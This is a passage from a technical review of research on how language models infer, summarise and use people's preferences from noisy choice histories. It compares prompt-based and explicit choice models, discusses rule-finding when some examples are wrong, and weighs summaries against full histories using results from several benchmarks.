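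GPT-5 came close to both failures in this experiment, depending on the length of the history. After seeing one choice from a customer with low risk aversion, it sometimes recommended putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive investment across a wide range of prices. No sensible customer would do this, since both investments are equally likely to pay. GPT-5 had apparently copied a pattern from that one choice. After seeing 25 or more choices from a customer averse to disappointment, it tended to recommend an even split at most prices, although these customers varied their split with the price.

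Kim and colleagues tested these models on choices without errors, so their results don't show how any of the models would handle noise. But a model that learns no more from 125 choices than from five would gain little from averaging the other 120. At an error rate of 0.30, the majority of five choices gives the right preference 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 gives it 98%.

### The same choices in a prompt and in an explicit model

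*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared two ways of predicting a person's next choice, using seven datasets of real people's choices, which contain errors. In the first, the language model Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, read a description of the person, their past choices and the new options, and gave a probability for each option.

In the second, the same language model answered questions about the person before seeing any of their choices, such as how many Swiss francs they would pay to save an hour of travel. The researchers converted these answers into starting values for an explicit choice model:

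P(option j) = exp(x_j · w) / Σ exp(x_k · w), summed over all the options k

Here x_j lists the attributes of option j, such as its price and travel time, and w lists how much the person cares about each. This is the logistic model from the first section, with each option's value calculated from its attributes. A statistical program updated its estimate of w by Bayes' rule after every choice. Since the formula gives even unattractive options some probability, the program can treat an odd choice as a possible error rather than fit it exactly.

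| Choices about | Accuracy from the prompt, no past choices | Accuracy of the explicit model, no past choices | Accuracy of the explicit model after past choices | Did the prompt method fall further behind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 44.1% | 61.9% | 81.1% (3 choices) | No |
| Swiss intercity travel | 56.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% (6) | Yes |
| New cars, United States | 47.6% | 52.3% | 67.8% (12) | Yes |
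| New cars, China | 41.6% | 43.6% | 54.2% (12) | Yes |
| Electric or petrol cars | 49.4% | 53.5% | 73.3% (3) | No |
| Beer | 48.3% | 48.2% | 73.6% (5) | Yes |
| Credit cards | 56.1% | 62.7% | 70.9% (11) | No |

The largest gap in the table, about 18 points for trips in London, arose before either method had seen a choice, so it doesn't reflect how they used a history. The beer survey is more informative because both methods began at 48% and the explicit model learned faster from the same choices. In the four datasets where the prompt method fell further behind, the gap reached as much as 17 points. In the other three, the prompt method improved about as quickly as the explicit model but started lower.

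Noise is only one possible reason for these gaps. Predicting a choice between three cars requires combining a dozen attributes with the right weights, and a language model that answers without reasoning first may do this badly even if the history is perfect. A current model with reasoning switched on might do better. The experiment does show that a simple formula could extract information from these histories that the prompt method failed to use, even though people's choices contained errors.

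The language model was also too confident about people it had never observed. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each of a Swiss traveller's trade-offs, it gave ranges so narrow that the traveller's later choices hardly improved the predictions. The researchers had to make the ranges about 16 times as wide before the program learned as quickly as it did with their standard setting. A model that writes summaries could likewise be too certain of its first guess about a person.

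The explicit model has an advantage, but it makes the restrictive assumption that w is the same for every choice a person makes. In six of the seven datasets, people answered a series of similar hypothetical questions, so their circumstances probably changed little from one question to the next. For user B, the same program would fit one compromise value for length unless the researchers included the kind of task as an attribute. A reader model with the requests in its prompt could in principle detect the difference between tasks without anyone specifying it in advance.

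### Real changes that a reader misses

The simple formula for an ideal reader at the start of this section uses only the totals, so the order of the choices makes no difference. Ignoring order is correct if the preference is fixed, as it is in the flight task. Reordering the history there left the trained models' accuracy almost unchanged, and Tsvilodub and colleagues treated this as a merit.

Ignoring the order of choices is a mistake when the preference changes. Suppose someone chooses short answers 16 times out of 20, then takes a job that requires explaining things to others and chooses long answers five times in a row. The totals are 16 to 9, and at an error rate of 0.20 the formula gives odds of more than 16,000 to 1 that this person prefers short answers. But someone who still preferred short answers would choose five long ones in a row only about once in 3,000 times. A reader would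 notice this if it allowed for change, but would attribute the five choices to error if it assumed a fixed preference.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. Its histories are conversations from 360 simulated users over six months, rather than pairs of answers. A user mentions a life event that has changed a preference but doesn't state the new one. For example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose among five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

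The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. When they answered wrongly about a changed preference, every model chose the outdated reply more often than the 25% expected if mistakes were evenly spread, and the difference was significant for 23 of them.

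The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without the history. This removed the questions where the most natural reply was correct, so a model that chose the most natural reply would score below chance. Some questions may also be unfair, since a new chief executive could easily still enjoy Socratic discussion. But neither point readily explains why the models preferred the outdated reply to the other wrong ones.

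To set a realistic rate of change, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, such as a new experience, each person rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement could be ordinary rating error, although three points would be a large error. Real changes are therefore probably common enough to matter in a history that covers many months. But most events leave people's preferences largely unchanged, so a reader that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong.

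Two of the newest models scored no higher when they received only the relevant conversations instead of the full history. Replacing the full history with passages selected by a search lowered every model's accuracy, because the conversation about the life event contains no mention of the new preference. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of those two models by 11 to 22 points. The researchers could write that sentence because they had created the change, but a summary writer would have to infer it from the same history that the models had misread.

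## How language models write summaries from inconsistent choices

A summary writer first picks attributes that could explain a person's choices, such as length or tone, and judges what the person prefers on each. The writer then decides how to handle the choices that don't fit and writes the summary. A preference can get lost at any of these steps, and a language model may do them all in a single pass.

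### Picking the attribute

Choices about routers, contracts, bread and spreadsheets can't be averaged until somebody describes them in the same terms. Once the summary writer picks length as the attribute, it can count each choice as a vote for short or long. If the choices were based on a different attribute, the majority won't show what the chooser preferred.

Suppose a third user, C, always chooses the answer that puts the solution first and doesn't care about length. In each of C's 40 choices, only one answer puts the solution first, and in 28 of them that answer is also the shorter one. C's record therefore shows 28 short answers out of 40 (70%), the same as users A and B. A writer that explained the choices by length would treat the other 12 as errors, although C made none. Another 400 choices of the same kind would only make the 70% estimate more precise. If the app later puts the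 solution first in its long answers and last in its short ones, the summary "prefers short answers" will mispredict C's choice every time.

A language model that considers many attributes will also find some that fit the choices by accident. Suppose it considers 50 attributes unrelated to what the person wants, each of which splits the pairs at random. Over 40 choices, each attribute has a 1.66% chance of producing a split of 28 to 12 or wider, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0166)^50, or about 57%. Real attributes overlap, which lowers this figure, but a language model can easily list dozens of differences between two answers.

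### One user's choices and four summaries

Liu and colleagues print 16 choices that one user made between comments in online discussions of American politics, together with summaries by several models. The models wrote a first summary from eight of the choices and then updated it with the other eight.

In the first choice, the user preferred a comment about citizenship in American Samoa to one calling for gun control. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, noticed this and wrote in its reasoning that the user might be less engaged with gun control. But its summary lists gun control among the serious issues that the user favours. The second batch of choices contained nothing about guns, so nothing in it contradicted the claim, and the updated summary repeated it. The model had read the choice sensibly and then reversed it while writing the summary. (One rejected comment is weak evidence in any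 case, and a better summary would not have mentioned guns at all.)

According to the updated summary, the user also values experienced leadership over charisma or populism. Liu and colleagues object that the user chose a comment asking for a charismatic, relatively young candidate. But the rejected comment also asked for someone charismatic, though with obvious contempt for the idea, so this choice is weak evidence about charisma. The user also chose a comment saying that the party needed someone who could get the job done and didn't need a fresh face. The evidence on youth and experience is thin and mixed, but the summary includes only one side.

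In about half of the 16 choices, the user passed over a joke or a sarcastic remark for a more serious comment, so a summary could fairly report a preference for serious comments. But once, when both comments were jokes, the user picked the one about a Trump campaign page that told people to vote on "February 23th". AlignXplore+, a model that Liu and colleagues trained to write summaries, described this choice in its reasoning as a sign of attention to detail in political campaigns. Its updated summary describes the user as someone who "consistently rejects" humour. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier model, AlignXplore, for much the same claim.

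They also gave AlignXplore+ the whole history at once, without the rejected comments. This time it wrote that the user was comfortable with sharp, sarcastic criticism of Trump. With the rejected comments gone, the mocking comments the user had chosen apparently carried more weight. But the user had also rejected several comments that mocked Trump, so this summary is incomplete too.

The reasoning behind AlignXplore+'s first summary shows no sign of counting. The model labels the choices one by one and then makes a general statement. A model could in principle weigh the choices without writing down a tally, but "consistently" is a poor description of choices that include a joke. Developers who want a count have to ask for one, for example by having the model mark each choice as for, against or irrelevant to a stated attribute and adding up the marks with ordinary code.

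In another test, the researchers mixed film choices into the same history. Qwen3-8B then wrote that the user avoids animation and children's films, but in the same sentence it gave *Home Alone* and *Who Framed Roger Rabbit?* as examples of films the user likes.

This is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate their model's advantages, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But they also report that when they simply prompted a model to summarise a user's history, the summary was often either too generic or too narrowly focused on one aspect of the user's preferences. Either kind of summary leaves out what the user wants less often.

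### Finding a rule when some examples are wrong

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used number puzzles to measure how far a few wrong examples mislead a model that has to state a rule. They showed models eight lists of numbers before and after some operation, such as removing the first number, and asked for the rule in words. To add noise, they replaced one or two numbers in the results of one, two or four examples. A model solved a puzzle only if its rule, translated into code, gave the right result for eight new lists.

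| Examples with errors | None | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 42.4% | 38.8% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-3.5, with revisions | 35.6% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Claude-2, with revisions | 36.0% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

A single bad example lowered GPT-4's score by less than four points, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-2 solved fewer than half as many puzzles as they did without it. They were weaker models, and the revision procedure may also have hurt them. In each of up to three rounds, the model proposed five rules and code tested them on the eight examples. The model was then shown where the best rule had failed and had to write a new one. The procedure stopped early only if a rule fitted every example. When one example was wrong, the right rule failed on it, so the model had to replace a correct rule. GPT-4 also did substantially worse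 after a single bad example when it used this procedure. Warning it that some examples might be wrong helped, but the loss remained large.

Qiu and colleagues read the successive rules and found that models tended to add an exception to a rule for a particular example and rarely wrote a new one. In one case, a model changed "remove the number 2" to "remove the number 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove the number 2".

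The same habit could turn a mistake into a preference. Suppose someone picks the short answer seven times and mistakenly picks a long answer about a contract once. The summary "prefers short answers, except about contracts" fits all eight choices, while "prefers short answers" fits only seven. A writer that keeps the best-fitting summary will keep the first one, which is wrong.

Newer models lost less, but still a good deal. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples per puzzle, told them that some might be wrong, and asked for the rule as a computer program without any intermediate reasoning. The table shows how many list puzzles each model solved.

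| Examples with errors | None | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.3% | 28.4% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |

With three wrong examples out of ten, the models solved roughly a third fewer puzzles. Results were less consistent when the models had to work out a cipher. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, GPT-4o improved from 68.3% to 75.3% when one example was wrong, while DeepSeek-V3 fell from 50.0% to 24.3%.

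Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual results change. Li and colleagues report a case where accuracy was unchanged although only 70% of the puzzles had the same outcome with and without noise in the examples. About 15% must have gone from solved to unsolved, and another 15% from unsolved to solved. Some of these outcomes might have changed on a second attempt even without noise. A test of preference summaries that reported only average accuracy could similarly miss that some people's summaries got much worse while others improved by luck.

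In the arithmetic puzzles, the wrong examples looked more familiar than the right ones. The right examples were sums in unusual number systems such as base 8, where 27 + 15 = 44, and the wrong ones were ordinary sums, such as 27 + 15 = 42. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 22% of the base-8 puzzles when every example was right, but only 8% when one in ten was an ordinary sum. Unusual tastes may cause the same difficulty. If someone prefers answers without an introduction but once clicks on a friendly opening by mistake, that click matches what a language model expects of people in general.

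### From number lists to preferences

We can't use these scores to estimate how often a summary writer will get a preference wrong. A list puzzle has one exact rule, so a model fails if it gets a detail wrong, but a summary can be partly wrong and still predict most of a person's choices. The models in these experiments are also old, and today's would probably solve more of the puzzles.

Preferences are harder in other respects. After the researchers changed one number in a list of seven, the other six still indicated the rule. But a misplaced click reverses the whole choice, and the wrong option looks as plausible as the right one. A puzzle solver can also assume that some rule fits every correct example, whereas even the best summary of user A leaves 12 of 40 choices unexplained.

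Bad examples affect people too. Qiu and colleagues asked people to write rules for 50 of the list puzzles and had others judge whether the person's rule or the model's fitted the examples better. Without a warning, one bad example in eight reduced the share of rules judged at least as good as the rival's by 58% for the model and 39% for people. With a warning, the reductions were 31% and 34%, so people's drop was no longer the smaller one. Even with the warning, the model's rules became less clear, while people's rules stayed as clear as before.

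User B chose short answers in 24 of 25 work tasks but in only 4 of 15 leisure tasks, so 12 choices are exceptions to "prefers short answers". A writer could handle these exceptions in several ways.

| What the writer does with the 12 long answers | Resulting summary | Correct predictions in 40 similar choices |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | Prefers short answers | 28 |
| Adds a hedge | Usually prefers short answers | 28 |
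| Lists them one by one | Prefers short answers, except about sourdough, jazz, ... | About 28, unless those topics return |
| Finds a condition | Prefers short answers at work and long ones at leisure | 35 |

Adding "usually" makes the summary a more accurate description, but only stating the condition helps the reader model predict when the user will choose a long answer. For user A, the same condition would make the predictions worse, so the summary should leave the exceptions out.

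### Checking a summary against the choices

A procedure for proposing and testing rules can allow for examples that don't fit. Li and colleagues had the model propose one rule from the full set of examples and others from random subsets. Code tested every rule on all the examples and kept the one that fitted the most. The model then revised that rule until it fitted a set share of the examples. If that share is below 100%, the right rule can pass even though some examples contradict it.

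The subsets help because some contain no errors. If three examples in ten are wrong, a random set of four has no errors one time in six, and at least one of five such sets has no errors about 60% of the time. With one wrong example in ten, this procedure raised GPT-4o's score on the base-8 puzzles to 51%, compared with 18% for the next best method.

A summary writer can similarly propose several statements and keep the ones that best help a reader model predict the choices. But it should check them on choices it did not use to write them, because otherwise an exception like "except about contracts" will pass. *Inverse Constitutional AI* allows only a few principles, which at least leaves little room for such exceptions.

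Liu and colleagues used later choices to check summaries when they prepared training data for AlignXplore+. A language model saw a user's earlier choices and a later pair of options, but not which option the user had picked, and wrote a summary of the preferences relevant to that pair. The model then tried to predict the choice from the summary alone, and the researchers discarded the summary if the prediction was wrong. Finally, the model merged the remaining summaries into one, which had to predict at least 80% of the later choices in the check. This makes a less common preference more likely to be kept, since a later choice about bread can produce its own summary.

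However, the researchers used only later choices to which another model, trained to predict choices, had given a probability of at least 0.90. This removes most slips, which no summary could explain, but it also favours a person's most regular habits. If length were all that mattered, a model with perfectly accurate probabilities for user B would give 0.96 to B's choices of short answers at work but only 0.73 to B's choices of long ones at leisure. The filter would keep nearly all of B's work choices and drop all the leisure ones, so a merged summary that said only "prefers short answers" would pass the final check.

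The reader that checks the summary can also make mistakes. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 work out the grammar of a small invented language. When a program applied the grammar that GPT-4 had written, it got every answer right in 85% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied its own grammar, it got every answer right in none of them. "Prefers short answers" is far easier to apply than a grammar, but a summary with several conditions is less easy. A weak reader may therefore reject an accurate summary in favour of a cruder one that it can follow.

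### An instruction to remove conflicts

The prompt also affects what a summary loses. Liu and colleagues prompt the model to update a summary by combining past preferences with current behaviour, "removing conflicting parts, and integrating new insights". The model receives the old summary and the new choices, but not the choices that the old summary was based on.

Suppose user B's first 20 choices are all about work, and B picks the short answer in 19 of them. The language model will write "prefers short answers" in its summary. It has no reason to add "at work", because it has seen only work tasks. Of the next 20 choices, five are work tasks, where B picks the short answer every time, and 15 are leisure tasks, where B picks the long answer 11 times. Long answers lead by 11 to 9 in this second set, which seems to conflict with the old summary.

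The instruction doesn't specify which side of a conflict to remove. If the writer removes the old statement and records that B prefers long answers, the summary fits only 12 of the 40 choices, and one of the 25 at work. If it keeps the old statement, the summary fits 28. It could also delete both statements, but the reader model would then have to rely on what generally makes a good answer. The best update, "short at work, long at leisure", fits 35.

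The second batch contains enough evidence to find this condition, since all five of its choices about work favor short answers. But the writer has to look for it, and an instruction to remove conflicts makes the writer more likely to delete something instead. If B's next 20 choices are all about work again, the summary may change back.

Removing the older statement is correct when a preference has really changed, as it had for the person who wanted longer answers after changing jobs. But whether or not the preference has changed, the model sees an old summary that records a preference for short answers and new choices that favor long ones. The prompt gives it no reason to treat the two cases differently.

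Liu and colleagues tested histories with more than one interest, and AlignXplore+ kept its lead over the other models as they mixed in more choices from a second subject. But they combined subjects with little overlap, such as politics and films, and deliberately avoided conflicting preferences. The test therefore shows that a summary can cover two subjects, which is easier than recording opposite preferences about the same thing.

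### Separating lasting traits from the situation

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try from the start to separate lasting preferences, which come from a person's personality, values and social identity, from situational ones, which concern style and the purpose of the moment. For each past choice, a language model looks for the lasting preference behind it and represents that preference as a list of numbers rather than in words. The system then replaces the list with the nearest entry in a shared codebook learned from many users. The codebook had 256 entries for one dataset and 64 for the other. When a new request arrives, a model reads the person's codes and the current conversation and writes a description of what the person wants this time, covering both lasting and situational preferences.

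The system therefore stores no sentence such as "prefers short answers" that user B's leisure choices could contradict. But it may not store B's habit either. Length is a matter of style, so the system has to predict it from B's codes and the new request. The prediction could be good if people with similar codes also prefer long answers at leisure, and poor if B is unusual.

User A poses the opposite problem. A prefers short answers both at work and at leisure, so the preference is lasting, but it falls under the situational category. The descriptions used in training can't correct for this, because the model that wrote them processed one choice at a time, and a single choice can't show whether a preference will recur.

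Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of real people's choices between a language model's answers. The table compares the same language model's predictions of these choices when it is given different information about the person. The SynthesizeMe method writes a description of the person and checks it on choices it has set aside.

| Information about the person | Prism dataset | Arena dataset |
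|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% ± 1.3 | 64.4% ± 3.9 |
| SynthesizeMe | 57.2% ± 1.3 | 64.9% ± 4.1 |
| Lasting traits, in words | 57.5% ± 1.2 | 64.1% ± 4.1 |
| Lasting and situational preferences, both in words | 57.1% ± 1.2 | 61.0% ± 4.1 |
| *EpiPersona* | 59.4% ± 1.3 | 66.1% ± 4.0 |

The gain over knowing nothing about the person is about three points on Prism. On Arena, which had only 284 test choices, it is less than two points and well within the margin of error. SynthesizeMe gained about one point or less on either dataset, so checking a description against a person's choices doesn't guarantee that the description is useful.

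Requests unlike those in the person's history provide better evidence for the separation. On these, the accuracy of *EpiPersona* was 0.04 lower than on familiar requests, while the accuracy of two methods that describe the person in words fell by 0.18 and 0.14. These larger drops would be expected if written descriptions include details of past situations that don't apply to new ones.

However, separating lasting from situational preferences didn't help when the system expressed both in words. Adding situational preferences to the written description left accuracy about the same on Prism and three points lower on Arena, again within the margin of error. Different models wrote the two descriptions, which makes the comparison less reliable. The benefit seems to depend on the learned codes, which people can't read and so can't correct the way User B could correct "prefers short answers" by adding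 "at work".

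## Summary against full history: theory and measurements

A flawed summary can be more useful than the choices behind it if the reader model handles those choices badly. Nguyen and colleagues compare the two by measuring a description's value in examples. A description is equivalent to ten examples if it improves the reader's predictions as much as ten more examples would.

### What a description is worth

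Nguyen and colleagues calculate this value for an abstract prediction task that translates easily into preferences. Suppose each answer has d attributes, such as length, tone and amount of detail, and a person gives each attribute a weight. Each example consists of one answer's attributes and the person's rating of it, which is the weighted sum of those attributes plus random error with variance 1. The reader predicts how much the person will like a new answer.

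A description offers a guess at every weight. Its *specificity* is

c = 1 / τ²

where τ is the standard deviation of the true weights around the guess. If the guess is typically off by 0.1, c is 100. The *reliability* of a description, p, is the probability that it concerns the right task at all. Otherwise, the guess has nothing to do with the true weights.

Take a description that certainly concerns the right task, and a reader that knows almost nothing else about the person. Each weight adds 1/c to the expected squared error, so predictions from the description alone have an error of d/c. Predictions from t examples alone have an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

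t = c + d + 1

The description is therefore worth c + d + 1 examples to a reader that has seen none. The extra d + 1 examples are needed because random examples give more information about some combinations of weights than about others. With five attributes (d = 5) and a specificity of 100 (c = 100), the description is worth about 106 examples to this reader, and still about 103 to a reader that has already seen 100.

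Most preference summaries leave out some attributes. "Prefers short answers", for example, gives no information about tone. A summary that covers only k of the d attributes is worth about k examples at first, because most of the remaining error comes from the attributes it omits. With a specificity of 100, a summary that covers three of five attributes is worth 3.2 examples at first and 44 after the reader has seen 100 examples, which fill in the other two attributes. A narrow summary can therefore be worth much more alongside raw choices than alone.

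The value falls sharply if the description might concern the wrong task. A reader that can't check this should trust the guess only partly, and even a perfectly specific guess then removes only a share p² of the initial uncertainty. Each of the first few examples removes about 1/d of it. However specific the description is, its value is therefore capped near

p²d

With five attributes and a reliability of 0.9, this is about four examples. In Nguyen and colleagues' illustration, which assumes a little more prior knowledge, raising the specificity from 1 to 100 increases the value only from 4.1 to 4.7 examples. Without the 10% risk, the same change increases it from 5.9 to 106.

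Examples can lift this cap because they show whether the description applies. After 100 examples, the description with a specificity of 100 and a reliability of 0.9 is worth another 83.5 examples. A vague description that is certainly about the right task can also start out worth 4.7 examples, but after 100 examples it is worth only 0.45 of an example.

A preference summary can describe the wrong person, if a household shares an account, or the wrong situation. User B's summary, "prefers short answers", applies to work but not to leisure. With a few of B's past leisure choices in the prompt, the reader model could detect the error. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend adding examples to any instruction that may be wrong.

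### Does noise make a summary more valuable?

When the random error in the examples has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the specificity measured in examples becomes

c = σ² / τ²

If σ is 60 and a description locates the person's preference to within 30, c is 4. If σ doubles to 120 and the description stays equally accurate, c rises to 16, because each example carries a quarter as much information. The formula therefore suggests that a good description is worth more examples when choices are noisier. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this with language models, since they kept σ at 60 in those tests.

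The inference assumes that the description stays accurate as the choices get noisier. But a summary writer usually has only those same choices to work from. The average of n of them has a variance of σ²/n, so the best description anyone could write from them has τ² = σ²/n, and

c = σ² / (σ²/n) = n

The information limit from the first section means that a summary of forty choices is worth at most those forty choices, whether they are noisy or clean. Noise can therefore favour the summary over the full history only if the writer also draws on other information, such as general knowledge about people, or if noise impairs the reader's use of the choices more than the writer's.

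A poor reader may also use the summary poorly. Nguyen and colleagues gave language models lists of numbers scattered around a hidden average, together with a sentence stating roughly where the average was and how far off that statement might be. To an ideal reader, the most specific of these sentences was worth about 35 examples. When the models answered without reasoning first, all five models tested got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of six models predicted almost as well as the ideal reader.

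In another test, the prompt warned that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, which made it worth 5.0 examples to an ideal reader. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this with reasoning, but got only about one example's worth from the sentence without reasoning. These prompts gave the margin of error and the risk of error as numbers. A summary like "prefers short answers" gives neither, so a model reading it has to guess how far to trust it.

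### What a summary leaves out

Researchers can reduce the effect of poor reading by training a separate copy of the reader on each kind of prompt. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues did this with people's ratings in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", a description of the values that might explain them. The reader, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile, the original ratings, demographic details or no information about the person. None of the people in the test had appeared in the training data.

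The researchers adapted Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information to test how much each kind of information reduced the reader's prediction loss on four large datasets of political and social opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. In all four, the original ratings provided the most information, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. Demographic details added little except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was a strong predictor.

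Up to 30% of the usable information was therefore lost. The lost part can't have been random error, because errors in old ratings don't help predict new ones. Some of it may have been in the profile in a form the reader failed to apply. The rest was real variation that the writer left out.

In the same study, Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. For the opinion survey and the toxicity ratings, the shared profiles predicted about as well as individual ones. Much of a profile's value on these tasks therefore seems to come from placing a person in a broad group, which would do little to preserve an unusual habit like user B's.

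Chen and colleagues tested every combination of trained and untrained writers and readers, all built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The table gives results for three of their datasets, in which each user has an assigned persona and a history of four or eight choices. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the information about the user shifted the reader's probabilities towards the preferred answer. A reader without this information scores 50% by definition.

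| Reader | Information about the user | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Choice history | 56.1% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| Untrained | Summary from an untrained writer | 55.6% | 51.9% | 53.3% |
| Untrained | Summary from a trained writer | 71.5% | 91.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained | Choice history | 73.9% | 95.1% | 65.3% |
| Trained | Summary from an untrained writer | 61.6% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
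| Trained | Summary from a trained writer | 80.1% | 95.8% | 72.4% |

On reviews, the untrained reader learned almost nothing from four past choices, but a trained reader reached 95% with the same kind of history. The information was therefore in the history, and a weak result from a raw history doesn't prove that the history was too noisy. When the trained reader was given an untrained writer's summary instead, it scored 17 points lower on reviews and 12 lower on explanations, so the summary must have left out a good deal of useful information.

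On a fourth dataset, from discussion forums, the reader was more accurate with the raw information than with a summary once it was trained. When the information consisted only of past choices, accuracy was 56.0% with the full history, 51.7% with an untrained writer's summary and 52.5% with a trained writer's. The raw information also gave higher accuracy in the three tests that used other kinds of information, including one that used only the user's demographic details.

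### Summaries from untrained writers

Most developers who add summaries to a prompt will not train the model that writes the summary or the model that reads it. *APeB* tests this case with real shopping records. A shopper types a vague query, views about 14 products and buys one. The model has to identify which product the shopper bought, given the query, the products and the shopper's earlier activity. In 500 of these sessions, GPT-5.2 turned that earlier activity into a list of preferences with supporting evidence, and the list replaced the full history in the prompt.

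| Reader | Purchase ranked first, raw history | Purchase ranked first, extracted preferences | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.2% | 24.4% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.9% | 24.8% | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 25.3% | −0.1 |

With 500 sessions, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, as large as the biggest gain in the table. Both prompts used the same sessions, so the comparison is more precise than one between two separate samples. Even so, Qwen3's gain of nine or ten sessions would be significant only if the two prompts led to different outcomes in fewer than about 5% of sessions.

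If the gains are real, they may come more from the model that wrote the preferences than from the removal of noise. Two models improved when they received preferences extracted by GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did not improve when it received its own. The extractor had also seen the shopper's query, so it could select the preferences that mattered for that purchase. A model that writes a summary in advance can't do this.

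A better prompt also had little room to improve the results. Over the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchase first in 23.8% of sessions with no history and in 25.6% with 60 selected records. Shuffling the histories lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 by a little over two points, so the history did contain some information specific to the shopper.

Chen and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they gave summaries to eight existing models on the explanations dataset. Each model answered with and without information about the user, and they asked GPT-4o which answer suited the user's persona better. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the answer written with the information, for five of the eight models.

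| Reader | Choice history | Summary from an untrained 3B writer | Summary from a trained 3B writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 19% | 63% |
| Mistral Small | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 60% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 75% | 71% |

All eight readers did worse with the untrained writer's summary than with the full history. Replacing that writer with a 90-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average to 64%, about the same as the 63% with the history. The smallest reader did worse with the history than with no information about the user, while the two strongest did better with the history than with the trained writer's summary. These models are now well behind the best available. If the pattern continued in stronger models, current assistants would have less need of a summary written in advance.

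However, the pattern did not hold on the other datasets. On reviews, the trained writer's summary beat the history by three points for Claude 4 Sonnet and five for DeepSeek-R1. On the role-play dataset, Claude's answers won 14% of comparisons with the history and 38% with the summary, so both made its answers worse.

### What training adds to the writer

In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train the writer and the reader together. The reader is a reward model, and the writer is rewarded when its summary helps the reader score the preferred answer higher. The histories contain only two to four choices. The table shows results for the smallest reader, which has half a billion parameters. For each row, the researchers trained the reader on prompts of the form listed in that row.

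| Information about the user | Cats or dogs | Helpful or honest answers | A mix of four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 58.1% | 52.7% |
| Choice history | 100% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| Summary from an untrained writer | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| Summary from a trained writer | 99.8% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| The user's true preference | 100% | 69.0% | 71.4% |

Summaries from the untrained writer were no better than the history. Summaries from the trained writer gained ten points when users preferred either helpful or honest answers, and did as well as a statement of the true preference. Each history had only two to four choices, which leaves very little noise to average out, so noise reduction is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

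Using a stronger model to write the summaries didn't improve the results. With summaries by GPT-4o, a three-billion-parameter reward model scored 59.3% on the helpful-or-honest task and 60.8% on the mix of four qualities. With summaries by a trained three-billion-parameter writer, a reward model of the same size scored 69.9% and 62.5%.

The summaries suggest that training taught the writer which attribute distinguishes the users in this dataset. Before training, it described one user as liking affectionate and playful pets, which fits both cats and dogs. After training, it wrote that a user wanted information about cats and not about dogs. Gaining this kind of background knowledge about the population is one of the two ways, described earlier, that a summary can outperform the choices it is based on.

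That knowledge may not carry over to other people. Nam and colleagues also trained on real conversations from 1,000 people. In new conversations with the same people, the trained writer's summaries gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for raw choices and 59.8% for a reader that ignored who was asking. For 308 people who were not in the training data, the summaries gave 59.7%, the raw choices 60.6% and the reader that ignored who was asking 62.9%. These differences are small, and they provide no evidence that the trained writer's summaries convey a new person's preferences better than the raw choices do.

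The same summaries did raise GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting these new people's choices, from 65.9% to 72.1%, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 74.35%. Nam and colleagues compared the summaries with no information about the person, not with the raw choices, so the GPT-4o result shows that the summaries contained something useful but not that they were better than a history.

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used longer and probably noisier histories, each containing 50 of a person's film ratings, book reviews or reviews of local places. Gemini 1.0 Nano-2 wrote the summaries, and a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, read them. Training rewarded Nano-2 for summaries that let Pro pick the person's next item from four options, and also for brevity.

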